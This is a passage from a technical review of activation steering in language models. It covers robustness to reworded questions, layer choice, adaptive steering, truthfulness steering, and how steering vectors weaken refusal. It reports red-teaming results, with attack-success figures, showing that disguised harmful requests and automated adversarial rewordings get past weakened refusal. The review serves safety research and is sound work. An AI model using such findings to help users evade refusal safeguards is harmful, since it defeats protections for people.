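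They made vectors in four ways. One was difference in means. Another, principal component analysis (PCA), pools the activations from examples with and without the trait and takes the direction along which they vary most. Nothing guarantees that this direction represents the trait, because topic or sentence length may vary more. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), originally a method for making models more truthful, trains a probe to tell the two groups apart and uses the probe's weights as the vector. ODESteer learns a score B(h) that is high where activations resemble the examples with the trait, then moves the activation uphill in small steps:

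dh/dt = ∇B(h)

The gradient depends on h, so each input gets its own push. The other three methods add the same vector to every input.

Three automatic tools then generated adversarial rewordings of the test questions. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, TextBugger mostly makes edits that look like typos, and BERT-Attack uses a small language model to propose words that fit the context. Each tool searches for changes that lower the steered model's probability of giving the persona's answer, while keeping the sentence above a minimum similarity score. The search stops once that probability drops below 0.3.

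### Direction and strength

Le and Le measure steering by its gain. For each question, they take the logit of the persona's answer minus the logit of the other answer, and compare this difference with and without the vector:

gain = (logit difference with steering) − (logit difference without steering)

Directional robustness is the share of questions on which the gain from steering is still positive after rewording. The strength-reduction rate is the share on which the gain is smaller than on the original question. If the gain is 0.8 on the original question and 0.7 on the reworded one, the question counts toward both measures. A larger drop would not change the strength-reduction rate.

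Both rates cover the questions on which the steered model gave the persona's answer a probability above 0.3 before rewording. Steering didn't have to raise that probability for a question to qualify, so the set includes questions on which the vector had no effect or lowered it.

The next table averages the results in Le and Le's appendix over the four methods and six personas.

| Model | Positive gain, original questions | Positive gain, reworded questions | Gain smaller after rewording |
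|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 42% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57% | 48% | 57% |

Across all five models, steering pushed in the intended direction on 58% of the original questions and 44% of the reworded ones. Le and Le emphasise the worst cases. With PCA on Qwen3-14B, the rate for self-improvement fell from 74% to 10%, a drop of 64 percentage points that their abstract gives as "64%". The appendix reports a slightly larger drop, from 93% to 28%, for difference in means on alliance building.

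No method was consistently robust. Difference in means went from 63% to 48%, ITI from 61% to 47%, ODESteer from 61% to 44% and PCA from 47% to 37%. Results also varied widely within a method. In Llama-3.2-3B, ITI kept a positive gain on 75% of reworded religion questions but only 49% of reworded conscientiousness questions. (For the largest model, the main table disagrees with the appendix. Its three columns match the appendix's figures for three other personas, so the labels are probably wrong.)

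Le and Le's claim that strength degrades on nearly every steerable input is close to true only for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B. In the other three models, the gain shrinks 47% to 59% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if rewording moved it up or down at random. The rate exceeds 90% in only 10 of the 120 combinations of model, method and persona, all of them in Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-14B.

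Even 50% is too low a baseline for rewordings found by search. The tools keep rewordings that lower the steered probability, and a low gain is one way to lower it, so the rate would be somewhat above 50% even if the gain varied randomly across wordings. The 80% and 85% still look like real losses, but the rate for typical users, who don't search for such rewordings, could be much lower.

### Inputs that steer the wrong way

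Earlier work found that steering can backfire even on unaltered inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used difference in means to steer Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on 40 sets of questions. On several sets, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer for almost half the questions. They called these questions anti-steerable.

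The answer format caused part of the variation in how well the steering vectors worked. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training data so that A and B, or yes and no, were the intended answer equally often. The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than the other, and the favoured answer differed between datasets. More balancing would not remove this bias, because the data were already balanced.

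A similar bias may explain why, in about half of Le and Le's 120 combinations, the share of original questions with a positive gain lies between 45% and 55%, and is often exactly 50%. A vector that pushed towards "yes" on every question would score 50% if "yes" were the persona's answer to half of them. It would still score 50% after rewording, and scores in the appendix often do stay at 50%. In those cases, the vector may have steered the model only slightly towards the persona, leaving little for rewording to disrupt. Le and Le argue instead that a rate near 50% has no room to fall, but the rate for PCA on Qwen3-14B fell from 49% to 21% on conscientiousness.

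Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, which changes the request much more than a paraphrase does. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation only compares the order of the behaviours, however, and the average effect was weaker under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a problem for a safeguard, because developers need steering most when a prompt has pushed the model away from its usual behaviour.

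Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the prompts used to build the vector instead. Their seven prompt types differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. On 36 sets of questions, the vectors from every prompt type moved Llama-2-7B-chat in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly best. With each type, the vectors moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

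The vectors differed much more than their effects, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 for the same behaviour. Sampling noise can't account for this, because vectors from fresh samples of one prompt type had a similarity above 0.99 with 200 or more examples. So if a developer rewords the training prompts and the vector's direction changes, that is only weak evidence that the new vector will work worse, much as Joad and colleagues found for refusal. However, Braun and colleagues always tested with the same prompt format, so their results don't show how any of the seven vectors handles a reworded question.

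The geometry of the training examples did predict how well steering worked. Each example gives a difference between the model's activations with and without the behaviour. Steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. Developers can check both before deployment. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* explores the same idea using further measures, such as the distance between the group averages relative to the spread within each group.

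Steering may also fail on reworded questions because of how later layers respond to the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines how much changing the vector along different directions affects behaviour. In the most sensitive directions, the later layers' response varies erratically from one input to the next. A vector with a large component in those directions could help on one question and backfire on another, and a paraphrase might be enough to switch between the two effects.

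### What the search changed

After the search, the steered models' average probability of the persona's answer ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, which Le and Le describe as a collapse in confidence. The stopping rule accounts for part of this pattern, because a search that ends as soon as the probability drops below 0.3 will leave many values just under 0.3 for any model.

The bigger problem is that the search targets the answer, which depends on the model as well as the vector. On conscientiousness questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the persona's answer a probability of 0.94 both without steering and with PCA steering. After the search, the probability was 0.14. Steering had no benefit on average here, so losing that benefit can't explain the fall. Across all the combinations, steering raised the average probability by at most 0.22 on the original questions, while the search lowered it by at least 0.31.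 Some of the extra fall could come from steering that reversed direction, but much of it probably comes from the model changing its own answer.

If the same search succeeded about as often against the unsteered model, its high success rates would be little evidence about steering. Le and Le report unsteered probabilities only for the original questions, in both the main tables and the appendix. The gain is a better measure because it subtracts the unsteered model's logit difference on the same reworded question. The directional and strength results therefore deserve more weight than the search's success rate.

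Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning. A similarity score can stay high even when a one-word change reverses the meaning of a yes/no question, and a model should then change its answer. Le and Le do not describe having human readers check the rewordings.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to refusal. The vectors had small effects on these questions, whereas Wang and colleagues' English refusal vector eliminated Gemma's harmful answers in most languages. A vector that strong can lose some of its effect and still change the outcome. But a user who wants a harmful answer has a reason to search for a wording that works, so rewordings found by search are more relevant to refusal than to a persona quiz.

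### Choosing the layer

Steering also depends on the layer where the developer adds the vector. Le and Le chose it with LayerNavigator, a method by Sun and colleagues that scores each layer from the training activations, without trial runs:

S = D + C

D measures how well a layer separates examples with the trait from those without it. C measures how consistently the pairs of examples align with the overall steering direction. LayerNavigator picks the layer with the highest S. To test the method's stability, Le and Le reworded the training questions with the same three tools, rebuilt the vectors and scored the layers again.

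Le and Le's abstract gives the largest shift as 17 layer positions, but their main table contains shifts of 20 for PCA on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and their appendix has one of 21 for ITI on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has only 28 layers. Each of these figures is already an average over the three tools. Typical shifts were smaller, averaging about 10 layers for PCA and 4 to 5 for the other methods.

The shape of the score curve did not reliably predict this instability. Le and Le compared the curves using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows one curve to stretch to match the other. ITI's curves changed least, yet its chosen layer sometimes moved far. When several layers have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can make a different one score highest.

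The developer fixes the layer before release, so a user can't cause this kind of shift. The result means a developer who had collected differently worded examples might have chosen another layer. To check whether that choice would be worse, Le and Le steered at every layer and found the one that worked best. After rewording, the chosen layer was further from the best one in 86 of the 120 combinations.

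These distances don't measure how much steering effect the developer would lose. ODESteer's results on reworded questions were nearly flat across layers, so missing the best layer by 33 positions, the largest error for ODESteer, may have weakened steering only slightly. LayerNavigator could also be far off without any rewording, as when it missed by 35 layers for PCA on the largest model's religion questions. Tan and colleagues instead tried every layer on held-out questions, found that the best one was remarkably consistent across behaviours, and chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. The instability may therefore come more from LayerNavigator's shortcut than from steering itself, though trying every layer takes more computation.

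### Building vectors from reworded examples

Le and Le also built vectors from the reworded training questions. With PCA and difference in means, these vectors handled reworded test questions better, most consistently in the mid-sized and large models. ITI improved less, and ODESteer hardly at all. Performance on the original questions mostly held up, although PCA vectors lost some effect at later layers in larger models. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer relying on it would miss some of the improvement.

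These results may overstate the recovery. The same three tools produced the training and test rewordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new vectors work on other kinds of rewording. The test rewordings also came from a search for wordings that defeat the old vectors. A similar search against the new vectors might find others that defeat them.

### Averaging over several phrasings

A gentler approach is to write each training example in several ordinary ways and average the activations. If each phrasing shifts the activation by its own amount n, and these shifts are independent and average to zero, averaging over k phrasings shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k, so four phrasings halve it. Difference in means already averages over many prompts, but it can't cancel a feature shared by one whole group, as in the toy example with commands and questions, unless the phrasings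 are mixed.

The best test of this idea comes from programming. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) edited the internal state of coding models to change which function they wrote. They computed each edit from "donor" prompts, applied it to a "recipient" prompt, and ran the resulting program against unit tests. When donors and recipient used different phrasings, the edits still mostly worked, but less often than with identical wording. Averaging each donor over three or four phrasings appeared to reduce this drop, even when the recipient used a phrasing that none of the donors had.

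In a related experiment, Christensen and colleagues computed an edit such as "square the result" from donors that differed from the recipient in function, programming language and wording. The edit produced a correct program in 48 to 111 of 160 cases, depending on the model. Pooling many donors worked better than using one in all four models, and random edits never worked. Pooling varied all three features together, so the gain can't be attributed to wording alone.

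Averaging can also remove something the developer wanted to keep. Christensen and colleagues invented a function that adds one to each digit of a number before summing the digits. In Gemma-4-31B, the state from a single donor program transferred the function in 42 of 50 cases. The average over donors written in different programming languages failed in all ten target languages, producing a plain digit sum without the added ones. A safety vector averaged too broadly could similarly keep a general tendency to refuse but lose the distinction that made the refusal appropriate.

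Averaging also corrects only the vector. The user's prompt still has one phrasing, with its own n, and a fixed vector adds the same amount to every prompt.

### Steering that adapts to the input

Adaptive steering changes the size of the push according to the current activation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a fixed vector with two adaptive methods. Both measure the projection ρ of each token's activation onto the steering direction, which shows how far along that direction the token already is. If ρ is above a threshold m, they leave the token alone. Otherwise, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves it to a target s, and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects it across the threshold:

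StTP: new ρ = s

StMP: new ρ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ), which is a full reflection when α = 1

An invented example shows what this could do for rewording. The threshold is 0, the target is 3 and the fixed vector adds 4.

| Wording | Starting ρ | Fixed vector | StTP | StMP (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Paraphrase that lowers ρ | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Paraphrase that raises ρ above the threshold | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

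When a paraphrase lowers the projection, StTP makes up the whole difference at that layer. But a paraphrase that raises the projection just above the threshold turns both adaptive methods off. This is harmless if the higher projection means the model is already behaving well, but dangerous if the wording raised it for some other reason. Conditional refusal steering has the same weakness because it also uses a threshold to decide whether to steer.

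Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, through system prompts, to be dishonest or dismissive, then tested whether steering could restore honesty and compassion. All three methods largely did so. The fixed vector's results deteriorated sharply after small changes in layer or strength, while the adaptive methods worked over a wider range. That tolerance would be useful if the best layer depends on how the developer worded the examples. The adaptive methods also preserved general abilities better, except when StTP steered Llama for honesty. Many tokens in neutral prompts fell near or below the threshold, so StTP steered them unnecessarily and reduced Llama's abilities.

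The honesty vector transferred well to MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, where StTP raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and StMP raised it to 75.5%. MASK's situations differ more from the training scenarios than a paraphrase would, which is encouraging. But Herbster and colleagues did not compare each question with reworded versions of itself, so steering could still fail on some wordings despite the higher average.

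ODESteer also adapts to the input, but it gave no consistent protection in Le and Le's test, which is a reason for caution about StTP. Its gain shrank on about 70% of reworded questions, slightly more often than with difference in means. If rewording changes an activation, it can also change a push that depends on that activation. Unlike StTP, ODESteer doesn't move every activation to a fixed target, so its results don't establish how StTP would perform.

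Steering can adapt during a reply as well. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, limit how many tokens a system may steer and choose which ones. Their simpler method steers the tokens least aligned with the desired behaviour. The other, CLABS, also takes account of recent tokens, and steers token t with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē, restricted to between 0 and 1

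where e is how far the current token falls short of a target alignment, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. If an unusual wording started a reply in the wrong direction, the shortfalls would accumulate and CLABS would steer more often. With the same number of steered tokens, the two methods changed behaviour more than other ways of choosing tokens and best preserved fluency.

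That comparison varied only the choice of tokens, so it doesn't measure how CLABS responds to rewording. CLABS measures alignment against an average and spread from calibration text, so a format that shifts all the projections could make it steer too much or too little until someone recalibrates it. Its feedback also needs time to work. Le and Le's questions call for a single yes or no, and a multiple-choice prompt may allow only one letter, so the answer is complete before any shortfall can accumulate.

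## How steering for another purpose affects refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to refusing dangerous requests, such as making them answer in JSON or stopping them from turning down harmless questions. The steering vectors they use can weaken refusal as a side effect. Refusal may drop only slightly on plainly worded harmful requests but much more on requests surrounded by text meant to hide or reframe them. A developer who tests only plain requests could wrongly conclude that the vector is safe.

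### Why disguised requests can fail first

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation h scores above a threshold along the refusal direction r. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the score to

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

The last term is the same for every input, so if r·v is negative, steering moves every request the same distance towards the harmless side. The requests closest to the threshold cross it first. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why vectors built from harmless data weaken refusal.

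In an invented example, the first coordinate measures refusal and the second measures the model's tendency to output JSON. The refusal direction is r = (1, 0), the threshold is 2, and the developer adds a JSON vector v = (−1, 3) with α = 1.

| Request | Activation | Score before steering | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | (6, 0) | 6, refused | 5, refused |
| Harmless but alarming | (2.8, 0) | 2.8, needlessly refused | 1.8, answered |
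| Harmful, disguised | (2.5, 0) | 2.5, refused | 1.5, answered |
| Harmless and ordinary | (0, 0) | 0, answered | −1, answered |

The vector points mostly along the JSON axis, and its cosine similarity with r is only −0.32. Steering with it still makes the model answer the disguised request, although the model refuses the plain one until the strength reaches 4. Because the disguised request scores below the harmless request that sounds alarming, any strength that stops the model from refusing the harmless request also makes it answer the disguised one.

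Real activations show some of this pattern. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that disguising harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B moved their activations markedly closer to those of harmless requests. Their plot shows only two dimensions of one layer, so it supports the explanation without proving it. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the activations of hazardous multiple-choice questions can be close to those of harmless requests even without a disguise. By the same arithmetic, any paraphrase or format change that lowers r·h leaves less margin for a steering vector to use up, though the steering studies below tested disguises rather than ordinary paraphrases.

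### Steering against needless refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which researchers call overrefusal. Goyal and Daumé steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to do this less often. They also measured specificity, meaning whether a steering vector changes only what it should, and divided it into three kinds. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact, which here means that the model still refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly. Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also stays intact when the inputs change, such as when a harmful request is disguised. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included tests of general specificity, two included tests of control specificity and none included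 tests of robustness specificity.

Goyal and Daumé compared five methods. The first uses difference in means, the second uses the weights of a linear probe, the third trains the vector directly to make the desired replies more likely, and the fourth combines that training with a probe. For these four, they added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of good behaviour. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts part of the second from the first, and removes the resulting direction from the activations.

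The robustness test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 disguises from a public collection. The table shows the results for difference in means. The safety score is 100% minus the harmfulness score that a guard model gave the replies.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
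| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

All five methods lowered the safety score for disguised requests in all four models. The drop was 19 to 30 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 5 to 18 points in the others. Goyal and Daumé's text gives the Llama drop as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting score. General knowledge and maths scores mostly held up, so a test of general abilities would not have revealed the loss of safety.

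The good results on plain requests are partly due to tuning. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming from compliance with plain harmful requests. They did not use disguised requests to choose it.

Plain requests also started further from the threshold at which the model stops refusing. If the safety score is read as the share of safe replies, steering with difference in means cut the odds of a safe reply in Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 2.4 for plain requests and 3.3 for disguised ones. Steering therefore weakened refusal of both by broadly similar amounts, but only the disguised requests were close enough to the threshold for the score to fall much. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because its score for plain requests didn't fall.

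Some methods reduce refusal of harmless requests with less loss of refusal on harmful ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, partial orthogonalisation raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests answered from 68% to 96%. It didn't reduce refusal of plain harmful requests, but it lowered refusal of disguised ones by 9 points, compared with 15 for difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered refusal of disguised requests by 25 points. For the other methods, leaving refusals of harmful requests out of the examples made little difference, so including plain harmful requests seems to have done little to preserve refusal of disguised ones.

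A shorter, undated text by Goyal and Daumé covers only overrefusal, with the same figures. The version in the conference proceedings adds a second experiment, in which steering models to rely on supplied text also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text. That makes the proceedings version better evidence that the loss of robustness isn't limited to refusal.

### Plain requests can fail too

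Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might use. They made a compliance vector by reversing the sign of a refusal vector built with Lee and colleagues' method, and a JSON vector by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 400 plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
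|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The benefits were small by comparison. In Llama-3-8B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 63% to 69%, and the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%. When an automated search disguised the harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 71% to 81.2%. The rise was smaller than on plain requests, partly because the unsteered model already answered most of the disguised ones. Plain requests are therefore not always the safer case. The outcome depends on the strength of the vector and on how firmly the model refused each kind of request before steering.

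The compliance result is unsurprising, since that vector pushes directly against refusal. The JSON result is less obvious, but Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal would normally begin. A reply that opens with a bracket leaves out the usual apology, as a letter-only answer does. They also mapped the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE and found that 58% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under JSON steering, though this is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

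In experiments on several open models, even steering in a random direction raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%.

### Predicting the effect from the angle

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examines steering vectors for nine traits in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors were made with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes the difference in mean activations between prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply.

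Li and colleagues found that, depending on the vector, steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, compared with the unsteered model. The change was typically below 15 points on plain requests, but simple disguises often produced increases of more than 30. In one of the exceptions, a self-awareness vector alone raised attack success on Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%.

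The name of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy vectors generally raised attack success, as one might expect, but vectors for coordinating with other AIs lowered it. The angle between the vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

and compared it with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. For one kind of disguise, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in slope in five of the six models. It explained almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, although it did much better there on plain requests and on the other disguise. Each model contributes only nine vectors, so these percentages are imprecise.

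The relationship was steepest in the largest model. In Qwen2.5-32B, each 0.1 increase in cosine was associated with a drop in attack success of about 19 points per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 points in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the angle. But r·v depends on the length of v as well as its angle, and the cosine measures only the angle, so longer vectors in the larger models could produce the same trend.

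Steering for another purpose can also make a model more robust if the vector happens to point along the refusal direction. In the Qwen models, however, a vector that pointed that way also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed the opposite way reduced them.

### Removing the part that weakens refusal

If the overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, a developer could subtract it before using the vector:

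v′ = v − (v·r)r

where r has length 1. In the toy example this leaves (0, 3), which still pushes towards JSON and no longer changes any refusal score. In the real models it helped much less. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. That is a small effect for a component whose size predicts the damage so well. The cosine may partly be a marker for other directions that also affect refusal, or later layers may recreate the component after the developer removes it. Li and colleagues suggest both explanations.

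In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), tried to learn the direction whose removal would best restore refusal of harmful prompts. They required the steered behaviour to stay close to the original and refusals of harmless prompts not to rise. The table shows attack success averaged over three traits and seven sets of harmful requests, one plain and six disguised.

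| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. Without limits on both measures, one Llama vector achieved low attack success by raising refusals of the harmless requests about 50 points.

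Li and Kasneci tuned vectors on requests disguised in three ways, and the improvement carried over, at least partly, to three other kinds of disguise found by search. Goyal and Daumé had warned that such tuning might not protect against new disguises. Li and Kasneci's result is the most encouraging for developers who want to steer without weakening refusal, although it comes from three traits in three fairly small models.

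The same experiments only partly fit the simple geometry. At strength 1.5, the original vectors raised attack success in Qwen2.5-7B by only 2 points on plain requests, but by 6 to 27 points on disguised ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on plain requests rose by 0.4, 8 and 24 points at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, as expected if steering gradually used up a wide margin. But reversing the vector in Llama also weakened refusal in some cases, and raised attack success by almost 24 points for one kind of disguise. A single refusal score can't explain this, because reversing the vector should then have strengthened refusal.

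### Testing many behaviours at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a broader test suite with 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination and four other areas. They steered three models on one behaviour at a time, using five methods, and measured what happened to the rest. They summarise the side effects as entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over the datasets outside the target area)

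Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but the result no longer shows whether refusal rose or fell. Averaging can also hide a serious failure on one dataset. If refusal fell by 40 points on one dataset and didn't change on 15 others, entanglement would be 10 points, the same as if refusal had changed by 10 points on all 16.

In the individual results, reasoning scores hardly moved, while social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting supplied text left it partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgements. These effects occurred even with conditional steering, which generally reduced side effects. Steering for an aim unrelated to compliance or refusal can therefore also weaken refusal of plain requests. However, Siu and colleagues kept only unmistakably harmful prompts, so their harmfulness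 test could miss damage like that in Qwen2.5-7B, where the original vectors barely affected refusal of plain requests but substantially weakened refusal of disguised ones.

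## Truthfulness steering and truth probes

Developers also use steering to make models answer more truthfully, and probes to flag false answers. Both rely on a truth direction in activation space, which separates true statements from false ones. Researchers have found such directions in many models, but they disagree about how well a direction learned from one set of statements works when the wording or format changes.

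### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method, known as ITI. Li, Patel and colleagues had found that probes on LLaMA-7B could distinguish true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model itself answered questions. ITI tries to close that gap by shifting the model's activations towards truth as it generates text.

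Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. They ran the model on each pair, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained a linear probe for each head. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs.

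They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting, and left the others alone. For each selected head, the intervention changes the output x to

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is the strength. With α set to 15, each selected head moves by 15 standard deviations. The system repeats this for every token the model generates.

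The direction θ can come from the probe's weights or from the difference in means between true and false answers. Difference in means worked better. It raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for probe weights and 31.2% for a random direction. (Le and Le used probe weights in their tests on reworded questions.)

### Why the gain depends on the answer format

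TruthfulQA has an open-ended version, in which the model writes an answer, and a multiple-choice version. Li and colleagues tested both.

| Model and data used to build the vectors | Truthful and informative, open-ended | Correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 5% of the questions | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, half of the questions | 30.5% → 42.3% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| Alpaca, half of the questions | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
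| Vicuna, half of the questions | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The open-ended gains were much larger in every row, and with the smallest training set the multiple-choice gain almost disappeared. Part of the reason is how the two versions are scored. In multiple choice, the model never writes anything. The scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers, so the result depends on

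log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

If steering raises both terms by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. In the open-ended version, steering that changes the first few words can change everything that follows. The model can also avoid a false answer by writing "I have no comment", an option it doesn't have in multiple choice. That response counts as truthful but uninformative.

However, steering can also improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA vectors, without further tuning, to three other question sets scored as multiple choice. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These modest gains on new subject matter are encouraging, but each question appeared in only one wording.

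*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. The combined score in the table is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 71.6% | 83.8% | 60.0% | 34.0% |
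| Arditi and colleagues' removal of a direction | 67.9% | 90.1% | 61.2% | 36.2% |
| Lee and colleagues' conditional steering | 67.7% | 86.2% | 58.3% | 33.9% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 48.7% |

Three of the methods slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy but lowered the combined open-ended score by 5 to 8 points. The combined score fell because the written answers became less informative, even though they also became a little more truthful. A multiple-choice test can't detect a loss of informativeness, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded that all three methods helped.

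### Steering only when an answer goes wrong

ITI steers every answer with equal strength, including answers that were already correct. Cheng and colleagues' FASB uses probes on 24 attention heads to decide when to intervene. After each token, it averages the probes' estimates of the chance that the answer is going wrong. If the average, p, exceeds a threshold β, the system deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering at a strength proportional to p.

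Going back matters because the probes often detect a false answer only after the model has begun to state it. Without this step, the combined score fell to 62.1%, which is worse than with no steering. Varying the strength mattered less. A fixed strength scored slightly higher on open-ended answers, at 82.1%, but reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 48.7% to 43.0%. Varying the strength may help in multiple choice because the system can steer more strongly on a false candidate than on a true one, so the effect no longer cancels out.

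Cheng and colleagues argue that deciding whether to steer from the question alone, as conditional refusal steering does, is poorly suited to truthfulness. Harmful requests often look harmful, but it is hard to tell from a question whether the model will answer it correctly. When they applied their probes to TruthfulQA questions without answers, most truthfulness estimates fell between 0.3 and 0.5, too narrow a range to be of much use.

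Reading the answer as well might reduce sensitivity to the question's wording, since two wordings can lead to the same false answer. But a rewording that lowers p could still stop FASB from intervening. The comparison used TruthfulQA's original wordings, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Faithfulness to supplied text

Another aim is to make a model rely on a document the user supplied, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. Goyal and Daumé tested this with altered passages. One said that the Duke Blue Devils won the 1994 college basketball championship. The Arkansas Razorbacks actually won, so a steered model should answer "Duke" when given the passage and "Arkansas" when given none.

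They also tried distractors, which are passages on a related topic that don't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. The model should ignore these and answer from memory. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's answer exactly matched the expected one, across five steering methods.

| Passage supplied | Unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Altered passage that answers the question | 0.35 | +0.17 to +0.22 |
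| None | 0.49 | −0.06 to +0.03 |
| Distractor | 0.46 | −0.21 to −0.25 |

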